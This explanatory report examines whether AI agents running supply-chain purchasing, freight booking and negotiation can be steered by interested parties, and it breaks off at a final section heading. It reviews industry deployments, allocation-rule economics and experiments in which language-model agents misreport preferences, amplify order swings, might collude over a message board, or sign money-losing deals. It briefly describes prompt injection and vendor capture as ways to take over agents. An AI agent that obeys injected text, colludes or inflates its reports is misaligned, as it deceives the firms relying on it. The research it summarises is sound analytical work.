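# Can AI agents that coordinate supply chains be manipulated by interested parties?

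## How do AI agents coordinate supply chains, and who gains from steering them?

A supply chain is the series of firms and steps that brings a product from its raw materials to the customer. Running one takes a lot of routine communication. Someone has to forecast sales, check stock, choose a supplier, agree terms, book a truck or a ship, and chase whatever is late. Companies have long used software for parts of this work. Since about 2023 they have also given parts of it to AI agents, which can read a supplier's email and act on it.

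An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to software tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. One agent may affect another by sending it a message or by writing a file that the other reads. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Steering or manipulating an agent means getting it to serve someone else's interest instead.

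The main difference between AI agents and older ordering software is that agents can handle free text. C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, spent about ten years building digital booking forms and data links for ocean and air freight, but automated only about 5% of booking requests. In *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs* (Salivio, 2026), the company's technology chief explains that the customer gets the quote but the customer's suppliers make the bookings, and one customer might have 50 suppliers. Agents can process those requests without a person handling each one. The same ability exposes them to manipulation, because they will also take in things a supplier should not be writing.

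### One order, from forecast to shelf

*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of six agents that the researchers built with a large supermarket chain. Because the system is a proof of concept, it is a better guide to how the parts fit together than to how they hold up in daily use. Suppose the chain needs 500 crates of tomatoes for a holiday weekend. At each step, it helps to ask what the agent reads, what it can commit the chain to, and whose information it acts on without checking it elsewhere.

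The first agent forecasts demand. It reads till records, loyalty-card histories and a calendar of holidays and promotions, and it relies on the people who keep them. It cannot buy anything, but its forecast goes straight to two other agents, and errors this early tend to go uncorrected. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of agents with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

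A second agent compares the forecast with current stock levels in the shops and the distribution centre, and sends a signal when tomatoes are going to run short. It relies on the inventory database, which can differ from what is on the shelves because of lost stock, misplaced goods and typing mistakes. The signal commits the chain only to starting a purchase.

The purchasing agent then picks a supplier. It reads delivery times, minimum order sizes and past prices, weighs each supplier's record on quality and reliability, and drafts a purchase order with a written reason for the choice. Some of the information it uses comes from the suppliers. The order takes effect only when a human manager approves it.

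The fourth agent is the first to deal with outsiders rather than the chain's own systems. It sends the order, confirms that the tomatoes are available, negotiates a delivery slot and follows up when nobody answers. Bandara and colleagues have in mind chains that buy from hundreds of local farmers and small firms. For many of these suppliers, the agent has little information beyond what the supplier tells it and the supplier's past record.

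Flowr's agent negotiates delivery slots, but other agents bargain over price and payment terms, and their authority to make deals varies considerably. Pactum, which sells negotiating agents, says in *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* that the buyer's team sets the limits and approvals, and the software settles routine deals within them. Vladimir Keil, who runs a competing startup called Lio, describes authority that grows with experience. According to 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview from October 2026, Lio's customers first have a person approve every round of a negotiation. Later they let the agent settle purchases worth thousands of dollars alone, then tens or even hundreds of thousands. Human engineers stay involved in contracts worth hundreds of millions.

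AI agents also help price and book international freight. Salivio's account of C.H. Robinson shows how much outside information goes into a single price. For a shipment out of Shanghai, one agent works out which of two ports the shipper means. Another checks the terminals' websites every day and monitors incoming email for fee changes, because the 43 terminals there charge different amounts and change them constantly. A wrong fee on one of those websites could end up in a customer's quote. Customers' own agents can already book shipments. Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026) carried an announcement from Flexport, a freight forwarder, that all its clients could now connect their agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to other software. Those agents can search rates, track shipments and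 book at a rate the client has already negotiated, returning a booking number and a transit time.

Flowr's fifth agent divides the incoming tomatoes among the shops and schedules the trucks, again subject to a manager's approval. The sixth monitors every stage for problems, ranks the alerts by urgency and recommends what to do. In a January press release, C.H. Robinson (2026) introduced commercial agents that do similar work, tracking down missed pickups and working out how to keep the freight moving.

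Humans do approve decisions in this design, but the manager mostly sees what the agents have prepared. If a farm's false figure enters at the fourth step, she sees it in a finished delivery plan with a rationale attached. Flowr also puts each question to several language models and has another model combine their answers. This should catch errors peculiar to one model, but it helps much less when all the models have received the same false figure.

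### What companies use, and how often their agents meet

C.H. Robinson is the clearest large example in late 2026 of a company using AI agents to coordinate supply chains. In a March statement, C.H. Robinson (2026) said it had hundreds of connected agents handling pricing, orders, appointments, tracking and invoicing, with quotes taking 32 seconds and orders 90. Its chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *Logistics company C.H. Robinson achieved a 45% productivity gain with AI agents*, that a quote used to take a person 20 minutes and that the company had built almost all of the agents in-house. By November it had extended them to ocean freight, air freight and customs papers. In these areas, Salivio reports, some single tasks take more than a dozen agents, and AI had produced over 80,000 quotes for more than 3,600 customers. All these figures come from the company itself. In October 2025,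 S&P Global (2025) reported that project44 and FourKites had built whole sets of agents for shippers, and that WiseTech was building agents for customs, tracking and accounting. The shipping line Maersk had launched an AI customs tool that June.

Negotiation by software has a slightly longer history. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported in about spring 2023 that Walmart was using Pactum's chatbot to negotiate smaller contracts for equipment it uses, not goods it sells. Pactum said then that the chatbot had dealt with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved Walmart 3% on average. It now advertises more than 50 large customers with combined spending of $55 billion, over 2,500 negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell, and a Walmart campaign in which 82% of suppliers preferred the software to a human. Pactum selects the successes on its customer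 page, so these numbers are better evidence of scale than of how well the agents bargain. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* reported in July 2026 that companies were still working out how much authority to give agents that were already closing deals.

Almost all the examples in the last two paragraphs involve either one firm's agents working with each other or one firm's agent dealing with people at another firm. The evidence suggests that it is still uncommon for two companies' agents to deal with each other directly. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups in mid-2026 and found that even inside a single organisation "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". The agents that faced outward were tightly restricted and did things like processing documents or answering customers' questions. The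 sectors they name do not include logistics, and C.H. Robinson's system, if the company describes it accurately, is an exception, though its agents coordinate with each other inside one firm.

AI agents do not yet deal much across firms, though people expect them to. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written for the business-software company Salesforce in December, opens with a car buyer's assistant talking to the sales agents of three dealerships "in the near future". Flexport's connection is a partial case because the client's agent operates a freight platform at a price already fixed and doesn't need to bargain. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) describes another partial case, in which the retailer introduced profiles, a gateway and terms of use for shoppers' agents.

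The true number may be higher than anyone has recorded. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can build an agent to deal with human suppliers and then find that some of them are using their own agents. The system then includes agents the company does not control, even though the company changed nothing.

This matters because of the rules that bind the agents, which Reid and colleagues sort into three governance tiers:

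- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent in the system and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents in a shared setting under common rules, which they agree among themselves or which an intermediary sets.
- In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and each side has to verify the other or go without trust.

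C.H. Robinson's internal agents belong to the first tier, and Walmart's gateway, where one company sets the terms for everybody's agents, looks like the second. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that arise once a system leaves the first tier. Agents with different owners may put their owners' interests above the common task by withholding or distorting information. No shared authority verifies the agents' identities. Each organisation also keeps its own logs, so when an agent in one firm acts on tainted information from another, the decision is hard to trace to its source. This is a position paper that argues from plausible scenarios, including joint disaster response, rather than measured incidents. Its point about incentives hardly needs an experiment, though, because firms in a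 supply chain have opposing interests in most of the prices they set with each other.

### Who would want to steer the agents

An interested party is anyone who gains or loses from the agents' decisions, whether or not they take part in the system. Most already have a legitimate way to reach the agents.

| Interested party | What it wants | Access it already has |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Bigger orders, higher prices, faster payment | Writes the offers, confirmations and booking requests that agents read |
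| Buyer | Low prices, first call on scarce goods | Sends forecasts and orders to its suppliers |
| Rival | The contract, or a competitor's prices and volumes | Its own bids and web pages, sometimes an account on the same platform |
| Software vendor | More use of its products, customers who cannot easily leave | Builds the agent, writes its standing instructions, ships the updates |
| Platform | Fees, and traffic for its own services | Sets the rules and the order of search results, sees both sides of a deal |
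| Insider | A bonus, a kickback, an easier week | Edits records, sets the agent's limits, approves its orders |
| Criminal | Money, goods, or data to sell | Little by right, but can send email and publish web pages |
| State | Supplies for its own population, intelligence, disruption of an adversary | Issues customs documents, and can put pressure on firms in its territory |

One company can fill several of these roles, and one transaction can involve most of them. When a Flexport client's agent books a container, the client is the principal, Flexport runs the platform and sells the freight, and a third company, such as the maker of Claude or ChatGPT, supplies the model. C.H. Robinson relies less on outside suppliers because it builds its own agents, although Kahn reports that some of them run on open-source models. According to Salivio, C.H. Robinson's customs agents read more than four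 dozen types of document from shippers, carriers and government agencies, so three outside groups with different interests supply information to the same workflow.

Different parties can gain different amounts from this access. A supplier can alter only its own offers, one at a time. A vendor that changes an agent's standing instructions can affect every purchase its customers make with that agent. An insider can affect fewer purchases than the vendor, but knows which orders nobody checks.

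### Four routes

An interested party can misreport its own needs, stock, costs or capacity through the normal channels. On a particular deal, it can also persuade an agent to accept worse terms than the agent could have had, or defraud it by deceiving it about who is selling or whether the goods exist. Venkit and colleagues describe a setting where such persuasion or fraud could happen, with imagined dealerships whose agents all try to sell the same buyer a car.

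Takeover goes further, because an outsider gets the agent to obey them instead of its principal. One method is prompt injection, which means placing text in a document or web page that the agent then follows as an instruction. The last route is capture, a lasting bias towards someone other than the principal that comes from the agent's design, training, data or instructions. It requires no break-in, and the vendor and the platform are best placed to do it. An insider who writes the agent's instructions can do it on a smaller scale.

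These categories sometimes overlap. For example, a court may well consider a lie about capacity to be fraud. It is still useful to treat misreporting separately, because it works on an agent that is functioning exactly as intended.

Suppose the chain in the tomato example wants a single supplier for all 500 crates, and a farm has only 300. If the farm admits this, the order goes to a bigger competitor and the farm sells nothing. If it confirms 500, the supplier agent records the confirmation and passes it on, the planning agent allots 500 crates among the shops and schedules trucks for them, and the manager approves a plan that looks sound. Only 300 crates arrive. The farm has sold all its tomatoes, but some shops have empty shelves for the holiday.

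The farm was entitled to send the message, which answered the agent's question, and every agent in the chain then worked as intended. Because the farm didn't steal a password or plant a hidden instruction, a security team checking the logs would find a valid confirmation from a known supplier. The risk of losing orders next season might deter the farm, since the purchasing agent considers reliability when choosing suppliers and a shortfall of 200 crates will count against it. The strength of that deterrent depends on how much repeat business the farm expects and whether anyone can distinguish a lie from a bad harvest.

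## Can a company gain by misreporting its needs or stock?

The farm in the tomato example overstated what it could supply. Buyers can also misreport what they need, and a shortage gives them a strong reason to. Economists explained this incentive in the 1990s, long before AI agents placed orders. Whether a buyer gains from a false order depends mainly on how the supplier divides scarce goods, and under one common rule the gain is large.

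### Ordering more than you need

A manufacturer often sees its immediate customers' orders but not what shoppers buy, so it can misjudge demand. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that distributors' orders for nappies varied more than consumer demand could explain. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analyse this pattern, which they call the bullwhip effect, in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. The variance of a firm's orders is larger than the variance of its sales, and the gap tends to widen along the chain from the shop back to the factory.

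Lee and colleagues show that sensible managers also produce this effect, which some earlier work had put down to poor judgement. They start from an imaginary chain in which demand is stable, supplies are unlimited, placing an order costs nothing and prices never change. Each shop then orders exactly what it sold in the last period, and there is no bullwhip. If demand can shift, managers revise their forecasts and order extra after a good week. If every order has a fixed cost, they wait and order in batches. If prices vary, they stock up during discounts. If they expect a shortage, they order more than they need because the supplier will share out the goods according to orders, a practice called shortage gaming. This is the only one of the four behaviours in which buyers misstate their needs on purpose. The others distort orders as a side effect.

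*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), an article for managers by the same three authors, describes several cases. When Hewlett-Packard could not make enough LaserJet III printers and rationed them, orders surged, and the company could not tell which were real. Once it stopped rationing, many resellers cancelled. Excess stock and unnecessary new capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars. Phone distributors also over-ordered from Motorola in late 1994. Motorola reported record earnings for the quarter, but its shares fell almost 10% when investors realised that the phones were sitting in dealers' warehouses.

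These striking cases were picked to make a point, so they are weak evidence of the problem's usual size. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* gives a better estimate from transaction records for 3,251 products over 1,370 days in a chain of 73 stores with one supplier. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to build up private stocks, which raised the measured bullwhip by 6% to 19%. In that chain, at least, gaming was common enough to detect but caused a fairly small part of the swings.

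The arithmetic is simple. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a case from an earlier laboratory experiment. A supplier has 90 units, and two retailers can sell 50 each. The supplier follows the proportional rule:

allocation = capacity × own order ÷ total orders

If both retailers order 50, each gets 45. If one orders 100 and the other stays honest, the first gets 60 and the second gets 30.

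An order of 100 is larger than necessary, since the retailer can sell only 50 units and could have secured them by ordering about 63. The honest retailer would then get only 40, but it could get its full 50 by ordering 78, and the first could respond by ordering 98. To get 50 units, each retailer has to order a quarter more than its rival. The experiment capped orders at 100, so the increases stop when both retailers reach that limit. Each then gets 45, the same as if both had ordered honestly. Neither can lower its order alone without getting less, and the supplier now has orders for 200 units when the retailers need 100.

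A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing course alone. Without the ceiling of 100, this race would have none. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that the proportional rule in general can produce no equilibrium, and that a retailer can then justify any order above its real need.

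The students in the original experiment mostly ordered between 60 and 80, rather than the full 100. Evans and Ganesh trained software on the same game using standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good results. The software learned to order the full 100. It was not a language model, but its behavior is a reason to doubt that automated buyers will be as restrained as human ones.

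### A rule under which exaggerating does not pay

The supplier can remove the temptation by dividing the goods under the uniform rule, which gives every buyer the smaller of its own order and a common cap. The supplier sets the cap so that the goods just run out. If it has 100 units and three retailers need 20, 50 and 60, the cap is 40 and they get 20, 40 and 40.

The retailer that needs 50 can't get more than 40 by lying. If it orders 500, it still gets 40 because the cap doesn't change, and if it orders 30, it gets 30. The same reasoning applies to the retailer that needs 60. The smallest retailer already has everything it can sell, and if it ordered 35, the cap would fall to about 33 and it would be left with 13 units it didn't want. The rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no retailer can do better than by ordering what it needs, whatever the others order. Cachon and Lariviere prove that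 the uniform rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which all the retailers order the amounts they want. The rule also works without payments, so an agency could in principle use it for relief supplies.

The proof assumes that a retailer cares only about how much stock it receives, not how much its rivals receive. Liu (2012) studied two retailers that compete for the same customers and found that the uniform rule no longer guarantees honest orders. This may be because a retailer can sell surplus stock to customers its rivals can't supply. In the example above, the smallest retailer took almost 7 units from each of the others by ordering 35, and it could sell its 13 spare units if their customers came to its shop instead.

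The rule also depends on the supplier knowing who its customers are. Suppose the retailer that needs 50 opens a second account and orders 25 through each. The supplier now has four orders, for 20, 25, 25 and 60, and the cap falls to 30. The retailer with two accounts gets its full 50, and the one that needs 60 gets only 30. Opening a second account may be hard for a supermarket that has dealt with the same supplier for years. It could be much easier on an open network of agents because, as Ko and colleagues warned, no shared authority verifies identities there.

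### What honesty costs

A truthful rule ignores who could make the best use of the goods. Suppose that, in the example with three retailers, the largest loses $10 on every sale it misses and the others lose $2. Total profit would be higher if the largest retailer got all 60 units it needs, but the uniform rule gives it 40. If the supplier tried to correct this by asking the retailers what a missed sale costs them, the other two could also say $10.

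In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere study a supplier whose retailers know their own best stock levels while the supplier does not. They show that many rules for dividing scarce capacity lead retailers to order more than they need. Under other rules retailers order truthfully, but Cachon and Lariviere prove that no such rule maximises the retailers' total profit. They also let the supplier choose how much capacity to build, and find that it may build more under a rule that retailers can manipulate than under a truthful one, though its capacity will still look much too small compared with the orders. Extra capacity makes shortages milder, so a rule that encourages exaggerated orders can have advantages even for the retailers.

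Car makers often use another method, turn-and-earn, which shares out scarce cars according to past sales. A dealer can't inflate past sales as easily as an order. But in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere find that retailers distort their sales instead, pushing them up when demand is low to earn a bigger share later. The supplier's profit goes up.

In all these cases the price is fixed. Honesty is harder to secure when the two sides also have to agree on a price. Suppose a farm can supply a crate for $6 and a shop can make $10 from it, and each knows only its own figure. They should trade, since together they would gain $4. But the farm is tempted to claim that its cost is $9, and the shop is tempted to claim that the crate is worth only $7. If both do this, they won't trade, because the farm's stated cost is higher than the shop's stated value.

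One way to make honesty safe is to give each side a price that its own claim can't change. The shop pays $6, the farm's stated cost, and the farm receives $10, the shop's stated value. Neither has any reason to lie now, but somebody else has to put in the missing $4. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem of 1983 establishes that there is no clever way round this. As Babaioff and Nisan (2004), in *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain*, state the result, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

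- Each side does best by reporting its cost or value honestly.
- Nobody loses by taking part.
- Every trade worth making takes place.
- No outsider has to subsidise the trade.

The theorem applies when neither side can be sure in advance that there is room for a deal. If everybody knew that crates always cost less than $7 to supply and were always worth more than $8, a fixed price of $7.50 would meet all four conditions.

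Babaioff and Nisan work through a small lemonade supply chain of lemon pickers, squeezers and drinkers. Honest bidding leads to the best outcome, two glasses with a total gain of $10, but the market has to subsidise each glass by $3. They also design rules that avoid the subsidy by giving up some worthwhile trades. A more capable AI agent doesn't remove this trade-off, which comes from private information and opposed interests. Firms that let their agents haggle freely have in effect given up the first condition and accept that either side may lie.

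### Who pays for an inflated order

When a firm in a supply network exaggerates its needs, the loser may be a firm with no connection to the original shortage, whereas with one supplier and two retailers it is obvious who loses. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, analyses a model in which every firm buys fixed shares of its needs from particular suppliers. Suppliers with too little capacity ration goods in proportion to orders, and a firm pays only for what it receives. Sanabria proves that inflated orders never reduce the total amount delivered and sometimes increase it, but they also change who gets the goods.

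One of the paper's numerical examples can be restated with flour. A bakery needs 20 sacks and buys half from each of two mills. A café needs 10 sacks and buys them all from the second mill. After an accident, the first mill can deliver only 5 sacks, while the second can still produce 22.5. If everyone orders honestly, the bakery gets 15 sacks, the café gets its 10, and the second mill has some capacity left over.

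Now the bakery doubles its order to 20 sacks from each mill. The first mill still delivers 5. The second has orders for 30 sacks and fills three-quarters of each order, so the bakery gets 15 from it and the café gets 7.5. The bakery has all 20 sacks it needs. Total deliveries have risen from 25 to 27.5, but the café gets a quarter less flour than it ordered because of an accident at a mill it never dealt with.

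The total rose because the second mill used its spare capacity, which the bakery could have achieved honestly by asking that mill for 2.5 extra sacks. The bakery would then have had 17.5 sacks and the café would have kept its 10, for the same total of 27.5, so this result does not justify lying. The fixed shares in this part of the model rule out such a request. The model also treats orders as free and leaves out the cancellations that cost Hewlett-Packard so much.

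Sanabria shows that when a single supplier is overstretched, customers with enough room to inflate their orders get everything they need, while customers already at their ordering limit get less than they would if everyone were honest. In practice, that probably favours large firms with generous credit over the small shops that share their suppliers.

### Whether AI agents learn to misreport

None of the studies cited here has language-model agents compete with other buyers for rationed goods. The nearest evidence is in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), which had agents apply for jobs, high schools and nursery places. Five applicants each ranked five openings, either truthfully or falsely, and a fixed rule then assigned the places. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran each combination of rule, setting, preferences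 and model 100 times.

Deferred acceptance and the Boston rule show the contrast best. Under deferred acceptance, a school holds its best applicant provisionally and can still switch to a better one. Applicants therefore lose nothing by trying for a popular school first, and the rule is strategy-proof for them. Under the Boston rule, which the city once used for its public schools, every acceptance is final. An applicant rejected by a popular school may find that their second choice has already filled up, so they can do better by ranking a safer school first.

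The agents responded to this difference, reporting truthfully almost every time under deferred acceptance and far less often under the Boston rule, where agents that misreported generally got places they liked better. In the settings comparable to an earlier human experiment, agents reported truthfully 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for the human subjects.

The agents handled some rules less well. Top trading cycles, a more complicated system in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, is also strategy-proof, yet Gemini's rate of honest reporting under it was mostly between 70% and 90%. Under another complicated rule, agents that misreported often ended up worse off. Hoshino and colleagues found that the agents named the rules and the best strategies in their reasoning, although the prompts gave neither. The models had presumably read about them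 in training. An agent might do worse with an allocation rule that a supplier invented, and might then lie when it had nothing to gain or stay honest when lying would help it.

The experiment also made lying unusually easy, because every agent knew everyone else's preferences. A buyer in a real shortage usually has to guess what its rivals will order. But the proportional rule is much simpler to exploit than the Boston rule, since a bigger order brings a bigger share whatever the others do. An agent that can work out when to put a second-choice school first can probably also work out that inflating its order will get it more stock. If so, a company that tells its agent only to keep the shelves full could end up exaggerating its needs to its supplier without anyone having decided to.

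### How far a false order could travel

A false order does more damage if firms further up the chain treat it as a real change in demand. In Lee and colleagues' model, even perfectly rational firms amplify such changes. If half of any unusual rise in sales carries over into the next period, a retailer's orders have 1.75 times the variance of its sales when deliveries arrive at once, and about 2.6 times when deliveries take two periods. The supplier then forecasts from those orders and amplifies the swings again.

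*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) measured the effect with language-model agents in an environment adapted from a classroom factory game. Four agents each run one company in a linear supply chain: a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers want 12 units per period, give or take 3, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. Each agent sees its own company's records and a public message board, and can order up to 60 units at a time if it has the cash. In half the games, a fire stops the supplier's production for three periods.

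Amar tested three small models and two simple scripts. One script passes on exactly the order it receives, and the other follows a textbook formula that keeps stock at a target level. The table gives the variance of each company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, averaged over three games. A ratio of 25 means orders swing about five times as widely as demand.

| Who places the orders | Retailer, no fire | Supplier, no fire | Retailer, with fire | Supplier, with fire |
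|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that passes orders on | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Textbook formula | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 |

Much of the amplification came from ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed a large order, even though the game offered no cost saving for ordering this way.

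Amar makes clear that the individual numbers in the table are not very reliable. When she reran Luna's games with the same demand and settings, the supplier's ratio in one game went from 8 to 134. The fire seemed to multiply the factory's ratio by six in one set of runs and made almost no difference in the other. Three games per condition are too few to say how a particular model reacts to a particular shock. The finding that models amplify demand more than the pass-through script is more reliable, because both models she reran did so at every step in both rounds.

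The agents could also have conspired through the game's message board. The rules banned side deals involving money, and Amar found no offers of one in a keyword search of the messages. The agents mostly used the board to share their orders, stock levels and forecasts, which was allowed. The lack of offers is mildly reassuring at best, because the search could have missed a discreet one, the agents had no way to transfer money, and they had been told that the game recorded violations.

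Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran more repetitions, with 30 games for each model. They used the Beer Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory try to meet demand at the lowest cost. Their best set-up had costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams. But some games went much worse than average. With the same customers and instructions in every game, agents using GPT-5 mini averaged a cost of 3,927 but reached 8,644 in their worst game.

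Even when customers bought exactly four units every week, orders varied from run to run, and the variation grew further up the chain and as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this agent bullwhip. Sampling each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and tend to overreact to backlogs or fail to account for goods already on the way. A sudden false order would exploit the same weaknesses. Training on simulated supply chains cut the average cost for one small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 1,585 to 952 and its worst case from 2,847 to 1,353. But when the researchers trained each company's agent separately on its own costs, as rival firms would probably have to, the extreme orders remained.

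Sharing information also steadies a supply chain, which creates an opening for misreporting. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the Beer Game with DeepSeek and GPT agents and found that the variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. When they gave the agents the other companies' stock levels and backlogs, the variance fell for every type of team they tested. Long and colleagues similarly found that telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. In both experiments the shared figures were true. Real companies would supply their own figures, and agents that rely on those figures to keep orders steady have no obvious protection against false ones.

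None of the studies cited here tested the effect of a deliberately false order or stock figure in a chain of language-model agents, though the amplification they found makes the danger plausible. A test would have to compare many games with and without the lie, because identical games can already differ by a factor of 17. This variation could also make real lies harder to detect. If a retailer's agent regularly orders nothing for two weeks and then asks for 24 units, its supplier will have trouble telling an invented surge from the agent's usual behavior.

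## Can a seller outbargain or defraud an AI buyer?

A seller can make money from an AI buyer by driving a hard bargain, which is legal, or by lying about what it sells. In recent tests, strong models almost never signed a contract that was certain to hurt them, but some gave away most of the gains from a deal. Nearly all of them also bought repeatedly from fraudulent suppliers, especially those that behaved normally until they were paid.

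### A negotiation with a known solution

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between pairs of AI agents. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from each company's flagship to an older, weaker model. In the standard game, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

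The buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two cases are equally likely. A buyer with strong demand has a reason to act as if demand were weak, because the seller may then settle for less.

Economists have solved this game, so Liang and Xu could compare each deal with the one perfectly rational bargainers would have made. In the solution, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side makes its best offer given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs rationally after every offer. If the seller goes first, a buyer with strong demand accepts at once, while a buyer with weak demand refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. If the buyer goes first, the deal closes immediately. Across these cases, a deal takes 1.25 rounds on average.

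In the main 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but took about three rounds. That delay matters little if a round lasts seconds, and more if a manager has to review each offer. Buyers with strong demand pretended it was weak in about 14% of their turns on average, though not mainly in the situations where, in theory, it would help them most.

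### Contracts that lose money

Every agent had instructions to reject any deal that would lose it money. The three flagship models never accepted such a deal when they bargained against themselves, and only 0.6% of the mid-range models' agreements lost money for one side. For the three weakest models, the figure was 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%) accounted for nearly all the bad contracts, and neither reasons step by step before it answers. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason first, and its rate was 2.9%. The two worst models are also the oldest, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

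In one of these contracts, a buyer with weak demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this "allows for a small profit margin". The offer was $60 a unit, the same price the buyer would charge its own customers. Demand averages 40 units but varies, and the buyer can't sell more than 40 in a busy period to make up for a slow one, so it sells about 36 on average. That brings in $2,160.63, and the buyer loses $239.37. In another negotiation, a seller asked for $900 for 45 units that cost $1,350 to make, and assured the buyer that the price covered the seller's costs.

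Ordinary software can catch both mistakes with two formulas:

buyer's profit = $60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − $30 × quantity

The program calculates its own side's profit and refuses to sign if the result is negative. It has to run outside the model, because models sometimes broke this rule even when it was in their instructions. Buyers broke it in 5.1% of agreements and sellers in 1.4%, perhaps because a seller only has to multiply two numbers while a buyer has to estimate its sales.

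This check would not stop the buyer from accepting a poor bargain. For 40 units and weak demand, it allows any payment between $1,200 and about $2,160. If the buyer agrees to pay $2,100, it keeps about $61 of a total gain of $961.

### Who gets the larger share

The buyer's share of the gains depended heavily on which company made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, the buyer got 91%.

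That last figure could mean that Qwen3-Max is an excellent buyer or a very soft seller. To distinguish between the two, Liang and Xu had flagship models from different companies bargain with each other. Qwen3-Max kept about 60% of the gains as a buyer but only 27% as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro kept 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, and GPT-5.2 kept 55% and 43%. Gemini tended to open by claiming more than four-fifths of the gains, whereas Qwen3-Max, as a seller, mostly answered with its costs plus a modest margin. Qwen3-Max made an average profit of $315 when selling to Gemini, while Gemini made $587 when selling to Qwen3-Max. Three of the 1,440 deals between flagships lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

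A more capable model got better terms against a weaker one from the same company. GPT-5.2 made $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, which made only $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Between models from different companies, general ability was a poor predictor of which got better terms, as Qwen3-Max shows. Most of these differences remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the main explanation. Liang and Xu could not identify which part of each company's training produces the differences, and nothing in the results suggests that anyone intended them. Still, a seller that found out which model a customer uses could, without lying, gain considerably by choosing its own model to match.

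The agents' instructions also affected how they split the gains. Each agent's prompt included a number for its patience, and both sides knew both numbers. At 0.9, a profit loses 10% of its value with every extra round, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. The side that loses more by waiting should concede more. Patient buyers facing impatient sellers got 71% of the gains on average, and impatient buyers facing patient sellers got 40%. The theory predicts 91% and 13%. The shares differed in the predicted direction but were much closer to an even split, which helps the side in the weaker position.

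The main experiment's four factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. Two negotiations with the same settings could still end very differently.

A company can set this number freely, and the true value isn't always the most profitable. When the penalty for waiting was low, five of the nine models did better as buyers if their prompts made them less patient than their principals. No model gained on average from understating patience as a seller. When the penalty was higher, seven of the nine did better as sellers if their prompts exaggerated their principals' patience. Real firms usually hide their deadlines, and Liang and Xu did not test hidden ones. But an agent that mentions in passing that its factory will stop on Friday has probably given the seller the same kind of advantage.

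### Evidence from open markets and competitions

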